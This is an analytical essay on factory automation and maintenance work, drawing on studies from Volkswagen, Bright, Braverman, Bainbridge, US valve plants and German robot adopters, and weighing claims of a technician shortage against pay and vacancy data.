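In Volkswagen's body shop, the share of workers who monitored machines more than tripled, and the share in skilled machine work more than doubled. Technology contributed to this shift, but so did the works council, which represents employees and pressed the company to give semi-skilled workers some of the better jobs that automation created. Without that pressure, Volkswagen might have employed more people to feed machines and fewer to monitor them.

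The table shows shares rather than the number of these jobs. Jürgens gives no similar breakdown for Ford or Toyota, but he reports the hours of work Ford needed per engine. The total, which includes indirect work such as maintenance, fell from 23.1 hours in 1914 to 16 in 1926 and 9.5 in 1974. By 2008, one of Ford's American plants needed 4.3 hours.

Suppose maintenance took up a fifth of the 9.5 hours in 1974, or 1.9 hours per engine. Maintenance would have had to take up 44% of the hours in 2008 to provide the same amount of work per engine. The share of maintenance workers can therefore rise a lot even as maintenance work per engine falls, and the number of maintenance jobs then depends on how many engines the company sells.

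Interviews are more encouraging than the American statistics. Russo, Simonazzi and Cetrulo (2023), in *Automation in the automotive sector*, studied two carmakers in Romania and two suppliers in Spain, and interviewed researchers, union staff and a personnel manager in Germany. They concluded that automation had reduced the number of line operators and increased the number of people in maintenance, quality control and logistics. Maintenance workers were in short supply in Romania. But the study did not count jobs across the industry, and managers are more likely to notice a shortage of technicians than a fall in the number they need.

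### Where the technical jobs went

Technical jobs increased most among engineers and technicians, not maintenance crews. Germany's car industry had 70,000 to 80,000 engineers and technicians in 2000 and about 160,000 in 2018. Japan had about 50,000 engineers in the 1990s and 100,000 in 2015. In the United States, the number fell to between 40,000 and 50,000 by 2009 and recovered to 63,000 by 2018.

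Most of this growth in engineering staff probably had little to do with looking after robots. Carmakers were offering more models, replacing them sooner and developing electric and self-driving cars, and the engineers hired for that work would not necessarily know why a robot had stopped. Krzywdzinski reports experts' estimates that more than 85% of the passenger cars built in the United States were designed abroad, which helps explain why the American numbers are low.

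In the car industry, technicians made up only about a third of "technicians and engineers" in Germany and about a quarter in the United States. This is another reason not to read the German plant study's gain in that group as a gain in maintenance staff.

### Mechanics outside the car industry

Car making is not typical of the whole economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 200,000 industrial machinery mechanics in the early 2000s and more than 400,000 by the mid-2020s. The number of millwrights, who install and move heavy machinery, fell substantially over the same period.

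The growth in the number of mechanics is good evidence that repair work can expand for decades while machines improve. It is weaker evidence about robots, because most industrial machines are not robots and many of these mechanics work outside manufacturing, for equipment dealers, repair firms and utilities. The bureau also revised its occupational classification in 2010 and 2018, and employers can easily report similar workers as mechanics, machinery maintenance workers or general repairers. Some of the mechanics may be doing work that factories once gave to their own staff under another title.

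### A forecast from 1983

In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), the economists Hunt and Hunt of the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research centre, forecast that the United States would have 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990. They expected the robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs and create 32,000 to 64,000, with robotics technicians as the largest group of new workers.

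That is two jobs lost and about two-thirds of a job gained for each robot. The loss happens to match the later German estimate for manufacturing. But robots spread more slowly than Hunt and Hunt expected, and the country still had fewer than 50,000 in 1990. Even if their ratios were right, both the losses and the gains would have been smaller than they forecast.

It is harder to check whether the technicians' jobs appeared. American employment statistics don't count robotics technicians separately, but group them with other electro-mechanical technicians. A factory could also train its own electricians to repair the robots. Then the work would exist, but the new occupation would hardly show up. Hunt and Hunt could forecast the work from the number of robots, but could not know whether employers would hire new people to do it.

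## Whether the remaining work needs more skill or less

Whether a factory hires new technicians or retrains its own electricians depends partly on how hard the new work is. One claim is that machines take over the easy tasks and leave people the harder problems. An opposing claim is that people end up watching machines they no longer understand. Both can be true in the same plant, and even of the same worker on different days.

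### Bright's 17 levels

In the 1950s James Bright of Harvard Business School studied American plants to find out what automation demanded of their workers. He ranked machinery on a 17-level scale of mechanisation, from the bare hand to a machine that anticipates what it must do and adjusts itself in advance. Jürgens notes that Bright called what he was measuring "automaticity", meaning how far a machine can do its job without human intervention. The table simplifies the scale and Bright's 1958 conclusions about operators.

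| Levels | What controls the work | Skill the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker, by hand or with a hand-guided tool | Rises |
| 5–8 | Mostly a fixed cycle or program | Starts to fall overall |
| 9–11 | The machine also measures the work and signals or records the result | Falls |
| 12–17 | The machine changes what it does in response to its measurements | Falls further, often to very little |

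Welding shows why the curve might rise and then fall. A welder with a powered torch has more to control than someone with a hammer, so the first steps up the scale call for more skill. A robot that repeats a stored program takes over guiding the torch. If it also has a sensor that tracks the seam and corrects the path during the weld, it takes over much of the work of noticing and correcting errors. The operator still has to load the parts and call for help.

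This mattered for pay because many companies set wages by job evaluation, which scores a job by what it demands of the worker. In a passage quoted in Unterberger's *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, Bright warned that the analysis would often lead to the conclusion that "this automated job is worth less than the former job".

The curve describes operators, and Bright treated maintenance separately. Repairs can get harder as operating gets easier, because sensors and controllers leave the operator with less to decide but give the electrician more to check. Even then, a plant may need only a few maintenance workers with the skill to understand the electronics, and can leave the others to grease bearings and change belts.

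Other researchers proposed similar scales in the 1950s and 1960s, but Jürgens writes that later research did not pursue the approach. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether Bright's curve fits modern robots.

### Deskilling and the German reply

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, made Bright's findings part of a larger argument in 1974. He believed that managers deliberately separated planning from doing because workers who only carry out instructions are cheaper and easier to control. Computer-controlled machine tools suited this purpose because a programmer in an office could decide how to cut the metal, and someone with much less training could load the machine.

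Braverman thought that technicians' jobs, too, consisted largely of routine work that employers could take from engineers and give to someone paid less. He pointed out that American draughtsmen averaged $170 a week in early 1971, hardly more than the $167 that craftsmen and foremen earned. If he was right, growth in the number of technicians would not show that factory work was becoming more skilled.

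Some long-run evidence supports him on production work. Kunst (2020), in *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers*, used data on jobs and wages from more than 160 countries and found that demand for skilled production workers, most of them in craft occupations, had fallen since the 1950s. Their relative wages and employment both declined as factories used more capital. This suggests that employers wanted fewer of them, because a shortage of craftsmen should have raised their wages. Kunst argues that technology can favour educated people and still deskill production, since many of the lost jobs had let people with little schooling learn a valuable trade.

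The German sociologists Horst Kern and Michael Schumann replied to the deskilling thesis in the 1980s. In the car, machine-tool and chemical industries, they found managers giving skilled workers broader jobs around automated equipment. An expensive line loses money whenever it stops, so it pays to have someone beside it who can prevent or deal with faults. Kern and Schumann thought less skilled workers could lose out. Volkswagen's body shop later had more skilled machine work, but many people still fed parts to the machines.

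A later study from their research institute in Göttingen, Baethge-Kinsky's *Digitized Industrial Work* (2020), covers newer technology in ten German companies. It draws on observation of 15 workplaces and interviews with 55 experts and 40 employees. Digital systems brought no general rise or fall in skill, though there was a moderate trend toward upgrading. Skilled workers who regulated automated systems still adjusted them and intervened when a fault seemed likely. Assemblers who followed on-screen instructions did the same monotonous, semi-skilled work as before. Managers in several companies had hoped to replace human decisions but left them to employees once the technology proved imperfect.

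Six of the ten cases involved a fully skilled workforce, and two others had a mix of skilled and semi-skilled workers. The results are therefore most informative about companies that already relied on trained people. An employer with few skilled workers might find Braverman's division of labour cheaper, even with the same machines.

### Bainbridge's argument

The same job can also become easier on most days and much harder on a few. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how this happens in process plants such as chemical works, and also gives examples from aircraft cockpits.

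Bainbridge's argument begins with the designer, who regards people as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. This is an observation about engineering practice, and she gives no data on how common it is.

Operators are left mainly to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. The evidence on monitoring is the strongest part of the argument. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect the event, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

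Companies install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more information into account. For the same reasons, the operator monitoring it cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the overall result seems acceptable.

Operators also lose practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and had to keep correcting. She infers that an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. But the studies compare two groups of operators and do not follow anyone losing a skill. She asserts that physical skills deteriorate when unused, and supports the same point about knowledge by asking readers to recall a school subject they once passed an exam in.

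The last step in the argument is that the operator needs more skill than usual during a takeover, because a takeover is most likely when the process is behaving strangely. This is persuasive, though it is based on reasoning rather than data. The operator may also know too little about what has just happened. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called suddenly to an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

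In 1983, many of the people who watched automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. That prediction depends heavily on how quickly people lose skills they stop using.

### What employers ask for

If automation leaves harder problems, we would expect employers to ask for more skill when they hire. Adrianto and colleagues found that employers in the United States did ask for more skill from people who work with robots. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Robots on the Workplace* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun), found that most jobs in the plants kept the same mix of skills, but the robotised part of the plant needed more design, production, maintenance, repair and programming skills.

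The American researchers used the adverts themselves to identify robot plants, which made a rise in technical requirements more likely to appear. Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026) avoid that problem in a Danish study, *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, by identifying automation from company accounts. They counted a firm as automating in the year its spending on machinery peaked, if that spending was above €15,000 and more than four times the firm's average. They compared the 4,982 firms that met these criteria with firms that had not yet automated.

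The study found no statistically significant change in the skills listed in job adverts for production workers. Firms hired fewer of these workers, and participation in retraining courses rose by 5 percentage points. Among managers and professionals, demand for soft skills such as communication rose by 8 percentage points.

These results don't directly contradict the American ones, because the Danish firms include shops and builders as well as factories, and they bought many kinds of machinery. The occupational groups also separate the people who look after machines. Fitters and electricians are grouped with production workers, but technicians are grouped with managers and professionals, so a change in any of these jobs could fail to show up in the average for its group.

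Job adverts may be a poor measure of how much skill the work needs. The automating firms' adverts mentioned about three skills each, and the researchers measured each skill as a share of all the skills mentioned. An advert for an electrician could list the same three skills even if the job had become much harder. The rise in retraining also suggests that some firms taught their existing workers what the new machines required, which adverts would not show.

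### The valve plants

Studying one industry in detail makes it easier to see why skill requirements change. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2004), in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, surveyed 212 American plants that make valves for pipes. Skilled machinists once shaped these valves on hand-controlled machines, but computer-controlled (CNC) machines now do most of the cutting. One plant needed seven machines to make a typical product in 1980, but by 2002 it needed only two, which were more advanced.

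Much of the skilled work is setting up the machine for each new batch. The operator enters the instructions, fits the cutting tools, makes a test piece and corrects any errors. At one plant that shared its records, the median set-up took 495 minutes, while an average run took 46. Newer controllers shorten the set-up because they are simpler to program and help select the tools.

Bartel and colleagues could not predict from theory whether faster set-ups would raise or lower the demand for skill. Faster set-ups reduce the amount of skilled work in each batch, but they also make small batches cheaper, so plants can take more custom orders, each needing its own set-up.

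Suppose a plant does 100 set-ups a year and each takes 8 hours of skilled work, for a total of 800 hours. New machines halve the time per set-up to 4 hours. If the plant makes the same products as before, it needs only 400 hours. If it switches to custom work and does 250 set-ups, it needs 1,000. With the same machines, the demand for skilled work depends on how many set-ups the plant's orders require.

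In the survey, set-up times for each plant's main product fell by roughly half on average between 1997 and 2002 (0.68 on a logarithmic scale). Plants that bought the new equipment moved toward customised valves, and their machine operators needed more skill, especially in technical work and problem-solving. *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009) reports the same rise in operators' skill requirements in Britain.

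This is good evidence against the idea that automation always deskills operators. It doesn't show that the machines alone raised the requirements, because plants changed their products and working practices at about the same time. The data also came from telephone interviews with the plants, and an employer may describe a job as more demanding even if the worker's daily tasks haven't become much harder.

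The result probably applies best to factories with varied products. A phone factory has fewer changeovers, so its operators do less of the set-up work that uses and develops their skills. The valve-plant findings and Bright's curve can both be right, since operators whose machines rarely need a new set-up may be left mostly with loading and watching them.

### Six weeks at an automatic sewing machine

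*Evaluation of Manual Skill Degradation Due to Automation in Apparel Manufacturing* (2021) reports an experiment with sewing-machine operators in Pakistan that directly tested whether practice matters. The researchers recruited 67 young men who had never done industrial sewing and trained them for four weeks to attach back pockets to jeans, a difficult operation that requires accurate alignment. Seven resigned, which left 60.

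The researchers divided the men at random into three groups of 20. One group continued on manual machines. Another moved to automatic pocket setters, where the men only loaded the fabric and removed the finished work. The third switched between manual and automatic machines every few days. After six weeks, all the men took a test on manual machines. The table gives each group's average before and after.

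| | Manual machines | Both machines | Automatic machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per cycle | 2.43 → 1.86 | 2.45 → 2.36 | 2.42 → 2.71 |
| Output per day | 154 → 188 | 152 → 150 | 153 → 125 |
| Right first time | 87.3% → 95.9% | 89.3% → 86.5% | 87.4% → 75.8% |
| Seconds on dexterity tests | 31.6 → 29.3 | 31.0 → 30.5 | 30.6 → 32.0 |

The men on automatic machines became slower, and the share of their work that needed correction rose from about 13% to 24%. Their manual output fell by 18%, while that of the men who had kept sewing rose by 22%. The researchers gave the automation group two hours to get used to manual machines again before measuring their performance, so the drop was more than initial clumsiness.

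The group that used both machines kept its speed and output, but its quality fell by a small but statistically significant amount, almost 3 percentage points. It also missed nearly all of the improvement that the manual group made. Automation can therefore make beginners lose some of the skill they have and keep them from developing more.

The researchers call this alternation refresher training, but the men spent roughly half their time on manual machines, which is far more practice than an occasional drill. So the result does not show that a technician could stay competent with one day of training a year.

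The experiment also differs from an experienced technician's job. These men had only four weeks of training, and people who have practised a skill for years may lose it more slowly. Sewing depends on hand movements, while tracing a fault depends more on knowledge and reasoning. The researchers cite a review which found that people tend to lose cognitive skills faster than manual ones, so skill at diagnosis could fade faster. The experiment supports the part of Bainbridge's argument for which she offered the least direct evidence, but it doesn't show how fast a plant's technicians would forget.

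### Repair and emergency takeover

People who look after machines need two skills that automation affects differently. One is repair, which is finding and fixing a fault, usually with the machine stopped. Workers practice this at every breakdown. They also need to be able to take over in an emergency and control a process that is going wrong while it is still running. They get much less practice at this because most faults never become emergencies.

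Suppose one technician covers 20 machines. Each repair takes 3 hours, the ten kinds of fault are equally common, and one fault in a hundred requires an emergency takeover. The table compares machines that each develop a fault every month with machines that each develop one every ten years.

| | A fault every month | A fault every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the technician sees in a year | 240 | 2 |
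| Hours of repair in a year | 720 | 6 |
| Average time between faults of one kind | 15 days | 5 years |
| Average time between emergencies | 5 months | 50 years |

When faults occur monthly, the technician gets regular practice at everything. With the more reliable machines, if faults occurred at random, about one year in seven would pass without any. The technician would meet each kind of fault about once every five years and might have forgotten what solved it last time. The chance of never facing an emergency in a 40-year career would be 45%.

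With only six hours of repairs a year, the technician would probably cover more machines or work for a contractor. A technician who covered 2,400 of the reliable machines would again have 240 faults a year to repair. Technicians can therefore keep their repair skill even when machines become much more reliable, if fewer people do the repairs. They are most at risk of losing it where a plant keeps a technician on site just in case, with little to do.

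Sharing technicians in this way does less to maintain emergency skill. Someone who covered 2,400 machines would face two or three emergencies a year, but would know little about the recent behaviour of the machine that failed. Bainbridge makes a similar point about operators who arrive early for their shift. They need to know what the process has been doing for the past half hour, as well as how to control it in general.

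Even repair practice can change without becoming rarer. One of the German companies in Baethge-Kinsky's study gave maintenance workers a digital system that showed fault reports, plans and the machine's history on a phone or tablet. Their work remained a skilled craft, but the company was also expanding preventive maintenance, so they did more planned work, spent more time analysing weak points and made fewer unplanned repairs. Analysing weak points may preserve diagnostic skill, but replacing parts on a schedule probably does much less to preserve it.

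Many factory machines don't need anyone to take over when they fail. A robot welding cell can usually stop, so the technician can look for the fault without also controlling the robot. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Her warning about human takeover matters more in a chemical plant, where stopping suddenly may be expensive or dangerous. She thought failures that develop within seconds needed an automatic response, because even a well-practised person would be too slow. Human takeover is most useful when a process can't easily stop but leaves the operator a few minutes to think.

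For those cases, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to teach people how to approach unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

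Operators gain experience by handling frequent alarms. When automation succeeds, alarms become rare and the employer has to pay for training to replace that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training. This need is easy to miss because a plant that has run for years without an emergency has had no recent failure to reveal that its operators are out of practice.

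## Whether factories train the next generation of technicians

Simulators and practice days maintain the skills of technicians a plant already has. New technicians take years to train, and a plant with a vacancy today can't wait that long. The number of technicians available now depends on how many people started training several years ago, and employers often have good reasons to leave that training to someone else.

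### How people learn the job

Formal entry requirements in the United States are low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights* lists a high-school diploma as the typical requirement, with no related experience needed. Mechanics usually need at least a year of on-the-job training, and most millwrights serve an apprenticeship of up to four years. Others take a two-year degree or a shorter technical certificate at a community college. Some start as operators, learn to clear jams and help with repairs, and move to maintenance when a job opens, often with employer-paid training.

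FAME, a programme Toyota started, combines several of these routes. Students spend two days a week at a community college and three in paid work at a local manufacturer, and graduate with an associate degree. Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute's *Taking charge* (2024) reports a placement rate of 90%.

Graduates still have to learn the machines in the plant that hires them. Jesh Ramesh, an engineer who used to oversee maintenance at ten pulp and paper mills in the American South, describes a mechanic called Craig in a September 2026 essay in *American Affairs*. Craig has 30 years of experience and can tell from the pitch of a squeal that a bearing is about to fail. Some paper machines have century-old frames and hardly any other original parts, and Craig knows which parts earlier crews replaced, which changes are missing from the drawings, and which pages of the manual no longer apply.

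This is tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. Some of it, such as the sound of a bad bearing, is hard to put into words. But a mill could easily record why it stopped using a certain lubricant, or when somebody last changed a control program. Ramesh writes that his mill didn't record these things because Craig knew them. A better technician makes the paperwork seem less urgent, and the mill loses more when he retires.

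When Craig leaves, the mill also loses a teacher. *Reshoring's Bottleneck*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that retiring workers take away knowledge that could have trained their replacements. If the mill hires an apprentice the month after Craig leaves, it fills the post, but she has to work out by trial and error what he could have shown her in an afternoon. To avoid this, the mill has to employ two people for one job for a year or more, an expense that is easy to cut.

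A new factory has accurate drawings but no technicians who know its machines from experience. They learn by dealing with breakdowns, so plant knowledge is scarcest in the first few years and again when the first group of technicians retires.

### Why plants prefer to hire someone else's technician

Suppose a plant spends $60,000 training an electrician to maintain robots, after subtracting the value of the work she does while learning. She is then worth $80,000 a year to any factory in the area. If the plant pays her $70,000 a year, it recovers $10,000 a year and breaks even after six years. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer her $75,000 and still gain $5,000 a year. If she accepts after two years, the first plant has lost $40,000.

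The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that many employers can use. Competition for workers raises a trained worker's pay by about as much as the skill is worth, so the firm that paid for the training can't get its money back. Trainees then have to pay for it themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn, and many can't afford to. A firm can recover what it spends on teaching skills that no other firm can use, because rivals won't pay extra for them.

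A maintenance technician has both general and firm-specific skills. Reading a wiring diagram is useful everywhere, while Craig's knowledge of his mill's undocumented repairs is worth little anywhere else. Becker's argument explains why a mill might not pay for courses in electronics. It doesn't explain why the mill failed to pass on what Craig knew, since a competitor would have gained little by hiring away the people who learned it. A more likely reason is that the manager had to meet that year's budget.

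Training is a worse investment when workers leave soon afterward. One executive told Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute that their company now expects even a capable recruit to leave within two years. *The Hidden Cost of Losing Mastery in Pulp and Paper Mills*, a trade article in Paper Advance, describes apprenticeships declining because too few people stayed long enough to justify them. Mills that train less have to recruit more from each other, which can shorten stays further and make training an even worse investment.

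Germany avoids much of this problem by sharing the work of training. An apprentice in a metal or electrical trade signs a contract with a firm for about three and a half years and splits the time between the firm and a public vocational school. Employers, unions and government agree on what training in each trade must cover, and local chambers of industry and commerce run the exams. The firm pays apprentices well below a skilled worker's wage, and by the later years they are doing useful work for it.

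The German certificate makes poaching easier, since every employer knows what it means. Firms train anyway, partly because so many of their rivals do too. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke gave a further reason in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998). After three years a firm knows which apprentices are good, but other employers can't easily tell. The firm can therefore keep the good ones while paying them somewhat less than their work is worth, which is how the firm in the example recovered its $10,000 a year. Collective wage agreements can also help by limiting what a rival is likely to offer.

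Even so, Deng and colleagues found no change in the amount of training at the German plants around the time they adopted their first robots. These plants may have relied on a system that was already producing suitable people. Technicians also gain much of their experience by learning on the job. In the ten German companies Baethge-Kinsky studied, digital work seemed to reduce the opportunities for this, although promoters of the technology had expected the opposite.

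American firms have to build their own versions of this cooperation. In FAME, for example, local employers share the cost of a course and all recruit from it. By early 2024 FAME had nearly 40 chapters in 14 states but had produced only about 1,800 graduates since 2012, or roughly 150 a year. Ramesh cites official projections of about 51,900 openings a year nationwide for industrial mechanics, machinery maintenance workers and millwrights up to 2035.

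Registered apprenticeships have become more common. Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute counted 59,500 apprentices in advanced manufacturing occupations in fiscal 2023, nearly three times as many as two years earlier. If each apprenticeship took four years and nobody dropped out, about 15,000 people would finish each year. The figure for maintenance must be much lower, because many apprentices drop out and the total includes machinists and other trades. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to plan for more than a million new active apprentices a year across all industries, but setting that target doesn't make companies less reluctant to train workers who may leave for a competitor.

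Community colleges have not filled the training gap with longer courses. The number of associate degrees awarded in the United States across all subjects hardly grew between 2011 and 2022. In subjects related to manufacturing, certificates grew more than four times as fast as associate degrees. People who earn certificates can start work at a plant sooner, but the plant then has to do more of their training.

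### The claimed shortage

The best-known figure comes from *Taking charge*. It estimates that American manufacturers could need 3.8 million people between 2024 and 2033 and that 1.9 million of those jobs could remain unfilled. The estimate has three parts:

| Reason for needing a worker | Millions |
|---|---|
| Replacing people who retire | 2.8 |
| Growth of the industry | 0.76 |
| Investment under three federal laws | 0.23 |
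| Total | 3.8 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 3.8 million jobs are therefore replacement hiring, although one of the report's charts labels them all "jobs created". The figures cover every job in manufacturing, from packers to accountants, and don't separate out technicians. The important figure, the 1.9 million jobs expected to stay empty, has the least clear basis. The note on the estimate lists official labour statistics and White House investment figures, but doesn't show how they lead to half the jobs staying empty.

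The sponsors of these forecasts have an interest in the results. Deloitte sells advice to manufacturers, and the Manufacturing Institute is the workforce and education affiliate of the National Association of Manufacturers, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. The institute's president, Carolyn Lee, says in ASME's *Manufacturing Faces Critical Gaps* that the forecasts grew out of an "after-thought question" in 2011, when employers said as many as 5% of roles were going unfilled. In 2021 Deloitte and the institute expected 2.1 million unfilled jobs by 2030. Large forecasts benefit employers who want public money for training, but that doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

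Ramesh makes a narrower argument, which he calls the automation paradox, that is more relevant to oversight jobs. A company that automates to escape a shortage of operators fills its plant with motors, sensors, bearings and gearboxes, all of which need maintenance. It can buy more production capacity, but its maintenance capacity depends on how many experienced technicians live within commuting distance. So the company has replaced a shortage of operators, who can be trained fairly quickly, with a shortage of technicians, who take years to train. Ramesh doubts that current AI can do the physical repairs.

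The direction of the argument is right for many plants, but a modern line can have more parts than the old one and still need fewer hours of maintenance if it fails less often. Ramesh's examples also come from old mills with heavily altered machinery, where Craig would have been just as hard to replace even without robots. Ramesh now runs a start-up that develops maintenance technology, so he too benefits if readers believe there is a crisis.

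The retirement half of his case is better supported. In North Carolina, workers aged 55 and over made up about 12% of the manufacturing workforce in 1994 and 30% in 2024, compared with 24% across all industries. The workforce in German plants is ageing quickly too. In the factories without robots that Deng and colleagues followed, the number of workers aged 55 to 65 rose by about 24% in four years, while the number under 35 fell by 4%.

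Employer surveys give different impressions of how hard it is to hire maintenance technicians. The Chinese edition of Ramesh's essay quotes one survey in which 60% of manufacturers found them very hard to hire, even to the point of a crisis, and another in which 29% of executives put them among the hardest jobs to fill, behind automation operators and quality engineers.

For *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing* (2017), Andrew Weaver and Paul Osterman surveyed nearly 900 American plants in 2012 and 2013, asking about vacancies instead of opinions. About three-quarters of the plants had no core production vacancy that had lasted three months or more. Plants that needed advanced reading or maths had more trouble hiring. This is strong evidence against a general skills crisis at the time, but unemployment was high and recruiting was easier than it would be a decade later. The survey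 also asked about the workers who make the product, so a plant that couldn't find an electrician could still report no difficulty.

Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School blames employers for much of the difficulty. In *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches* (2015), he argued that companies had cut back on training and wanted recruits who could do the job from the first day, often without offering the pay that would attract them. *Taking charge* partly supports him, because it found too few applicants for unskilled posts as well as skilled ones, and a lack of training can't explain a shortage of applicants for jobs that require none.

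### What pay and vacancies show

Technicians' pay did not rise faster than other people's between May 2021 and May 2024, when complaints about shortages were common. It should have if plants were competing hard for scarce technicians. The table uses official median pay for industrial machinery mechanics, machinery maintenance workers and millwrights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes the 2024 figure for all occupations.

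| | May 2021 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights | $59,380 | $63,510 | +7% |
| All occupations | $45,760 | $49,500 | +8% |
| Consumer prices | – | – | +17% |

Maintenance workers still earned 28% more than the typical worker, down from 30% three years earlier, and their median pay had fallen by about 8% after inflation.

The longer record looks similar. Industrial machinery mechanics earned an average of $48,030 a year in May 2011, 6% above the national average (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*). By May 2025 the national average had reached $69,770 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026), so mechanics would have had to average about $74,000 to keep the same lead. They probably didn't, because half of them earned less than $63,760 in 2024 (O*NET OnLine, *National Wages*). The comparison of medians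 is fairer, though, because high salaries in other fields pull up the national average.

A plant can be short of technicians even if their pay is flat. Suppose it has eight technicians earning $64,000 each, and the only suitable candidate wants $70,000. If the plant has to raise the other eight to match, hiring the candidate costs it $118,000 in the first year, so it may leave the post empty and complain of a shortage. That complaint would be honest, though Cappelli would still be right that higher pay would fill the job. Retirements can also hide pay rises. If a plant replaces a technician earning $85,000 with a beginner earning $50,000, average pay can fall even if everyone else gets a raise.

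Local shortages can also be missed in national figures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, mechanics made up 8% of the workforce in pulp, paper and paperboard mills in May 2023 and earned an average of $77,950 there, compared with $40,590 in apparel knitting mills. A knitting mill near a paper mill may well be unable to keep a mechanic because of that pay gap, even if the country has enough mechanics.

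Official vacancy statistics are less helpful because they cover whole industries rather than individual occupations. Manufacturers' job openings roughly halved between 2022 and 2025, and employment fell from close to 13 million in January 2024 to about 12.7 million by late 2025. If manufacturers could not find the workers they wanted, employment might still have fallen, but openings should have stayed high. Weaker demand for workers explains both declines better than a shortage does, at least for manufacturing as a whole.

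The projected 51,900 openings a year are new jobs plus replacements for workers who leave, not current vacancies. About 547,300 people worked in these maintenance occupations in 2025, and the official forecast is 14% growth by 2035, or about 7,700 new jobs a year. The other 44,200 openings, 85% of the total, would come from people retiring or moving to other work, which is about 7.5% of the workforce each year. If employers could cut that rate to 6.5%, they would need nearly 6,000 fewer recruits a year, equal to most of the 7,700 needed for growth. Keeping technicians may be cheaper than training more of them.

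The number of mechanics in American manufacturing rose by 47% between 2010 and 2025, according to a 2026 study of technicians by Deloitte and The Manufacturing Institute, so someone has clearly been training them. The study forecasts that technician jobs in manufacturing could grow six times as fast as production jobs by 2030. But the forecast extends past growth rates, so it assumes that demand will continue and that the supply of trained people will keep up.

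The evidence does not support a national shortage of technicians severe enough to drive up pay. Particular plants could still be short of experienced people, and headcounts would not show this, because an apprentice and a technician with 30 years' experience each count as one mechanic.

### Who got in at German plants

Robots seem to have been good for young workers at the German plants that adopted them. Deng and colleagues found that, relative to other plants, the number of workers aged 20 to 34 rose by 11% in the year the robots arrived and by 13% a year later. But they report that growth among technicians and engineers was concentrated among people aged 35 to 54. The table gives the change by the year after adoption, with 95% ranges calculated from their estimates.

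| Age | Simple manual | Qualified manual | Technicians and engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | +15% (0% to +32%) | +11% (−3% to +27%) | +8% (−5% to +23%) |
| 35–54 | +1% (−10% to +13%) | +5% (−7% to +19%) | +11% (+1% to +22%) |
| 55–65 | +6% (−4% to +17%) | +10% (−3% to +26%) | +2% (−8% to +13%) |

The estimated gain is 11% for middle-aged technicians and engineers and 8% for young ones. Only the first figure clearly differs from zero, but the gap between the two is far too small to show that plants preferred experience. In a plant of 223 people, the estimates amount to about 1.5 more middle-aged technicians or engineers and 0.5 more young ones, largely because there were twice as many middle-aged ones to begin with.

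Young people's biggest percentage gain was in simple manual jobs, but about two-thirds of that gain came before the robots arrived, so growing plants may have hired young people first and bought robots afterwards. Qualified manual jobs, which include those of newly trained fitters and electricians, are more relevant to maintenance. The estimates for these jobs suggest gains at every age but don't establish any of them.

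German areas with more robots offered fewer openings to young people, which seems to conflict with the gains at plants that adopted robots. Deng and colleagues suggest that the losses were at plants without robots, where the number of young workers fell by about 4% over four years. By a rough calculation from their averages, the 116 adopters gained about 600 to 700 young workers while the 1,962 other plants lost about 1,600, a net loss that could explain the regional pattern.

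The findings are compatible, but they don't show that robots caused the losses. Germany has fewer young people than it used to, which would have affected plants without robots anyway. The regional study also covers 1994 to 2014, before these plants adopted robots between 2015 and 2018. Whatever the cause, the openings for school leavers are at fewer and larger firms, and a town whose factories have not automated may have fewer than it did.

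### From operator to technician

Lynn Wu, one of the researchers behind the Canadian study of robots and managers, told Knowledge at Wharton that "now the career ladder is broken". The businesses that bought robots had fewer middle-skilled workers and supervisors, so people could still get entry-level jobs but had fewer jobs to move up to. Wu expects new middle-skilled work to appear, including jobs for robot technicians. She is more worried about the speed of the change, because she thinks companies will have five or ten years to retrain people, compared with 30 or 40 when factories switched from steam to electricity.

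Her evidence covers the number of jobs at each level but doesn't follow individual workers, so it can't show how many operators used to become technicians or whether fewer do now. None of the plant and firm studies of robots measures this either. The middle-aged technicians whom German plants added could be outside recruits or former fitters from the same shop floor.

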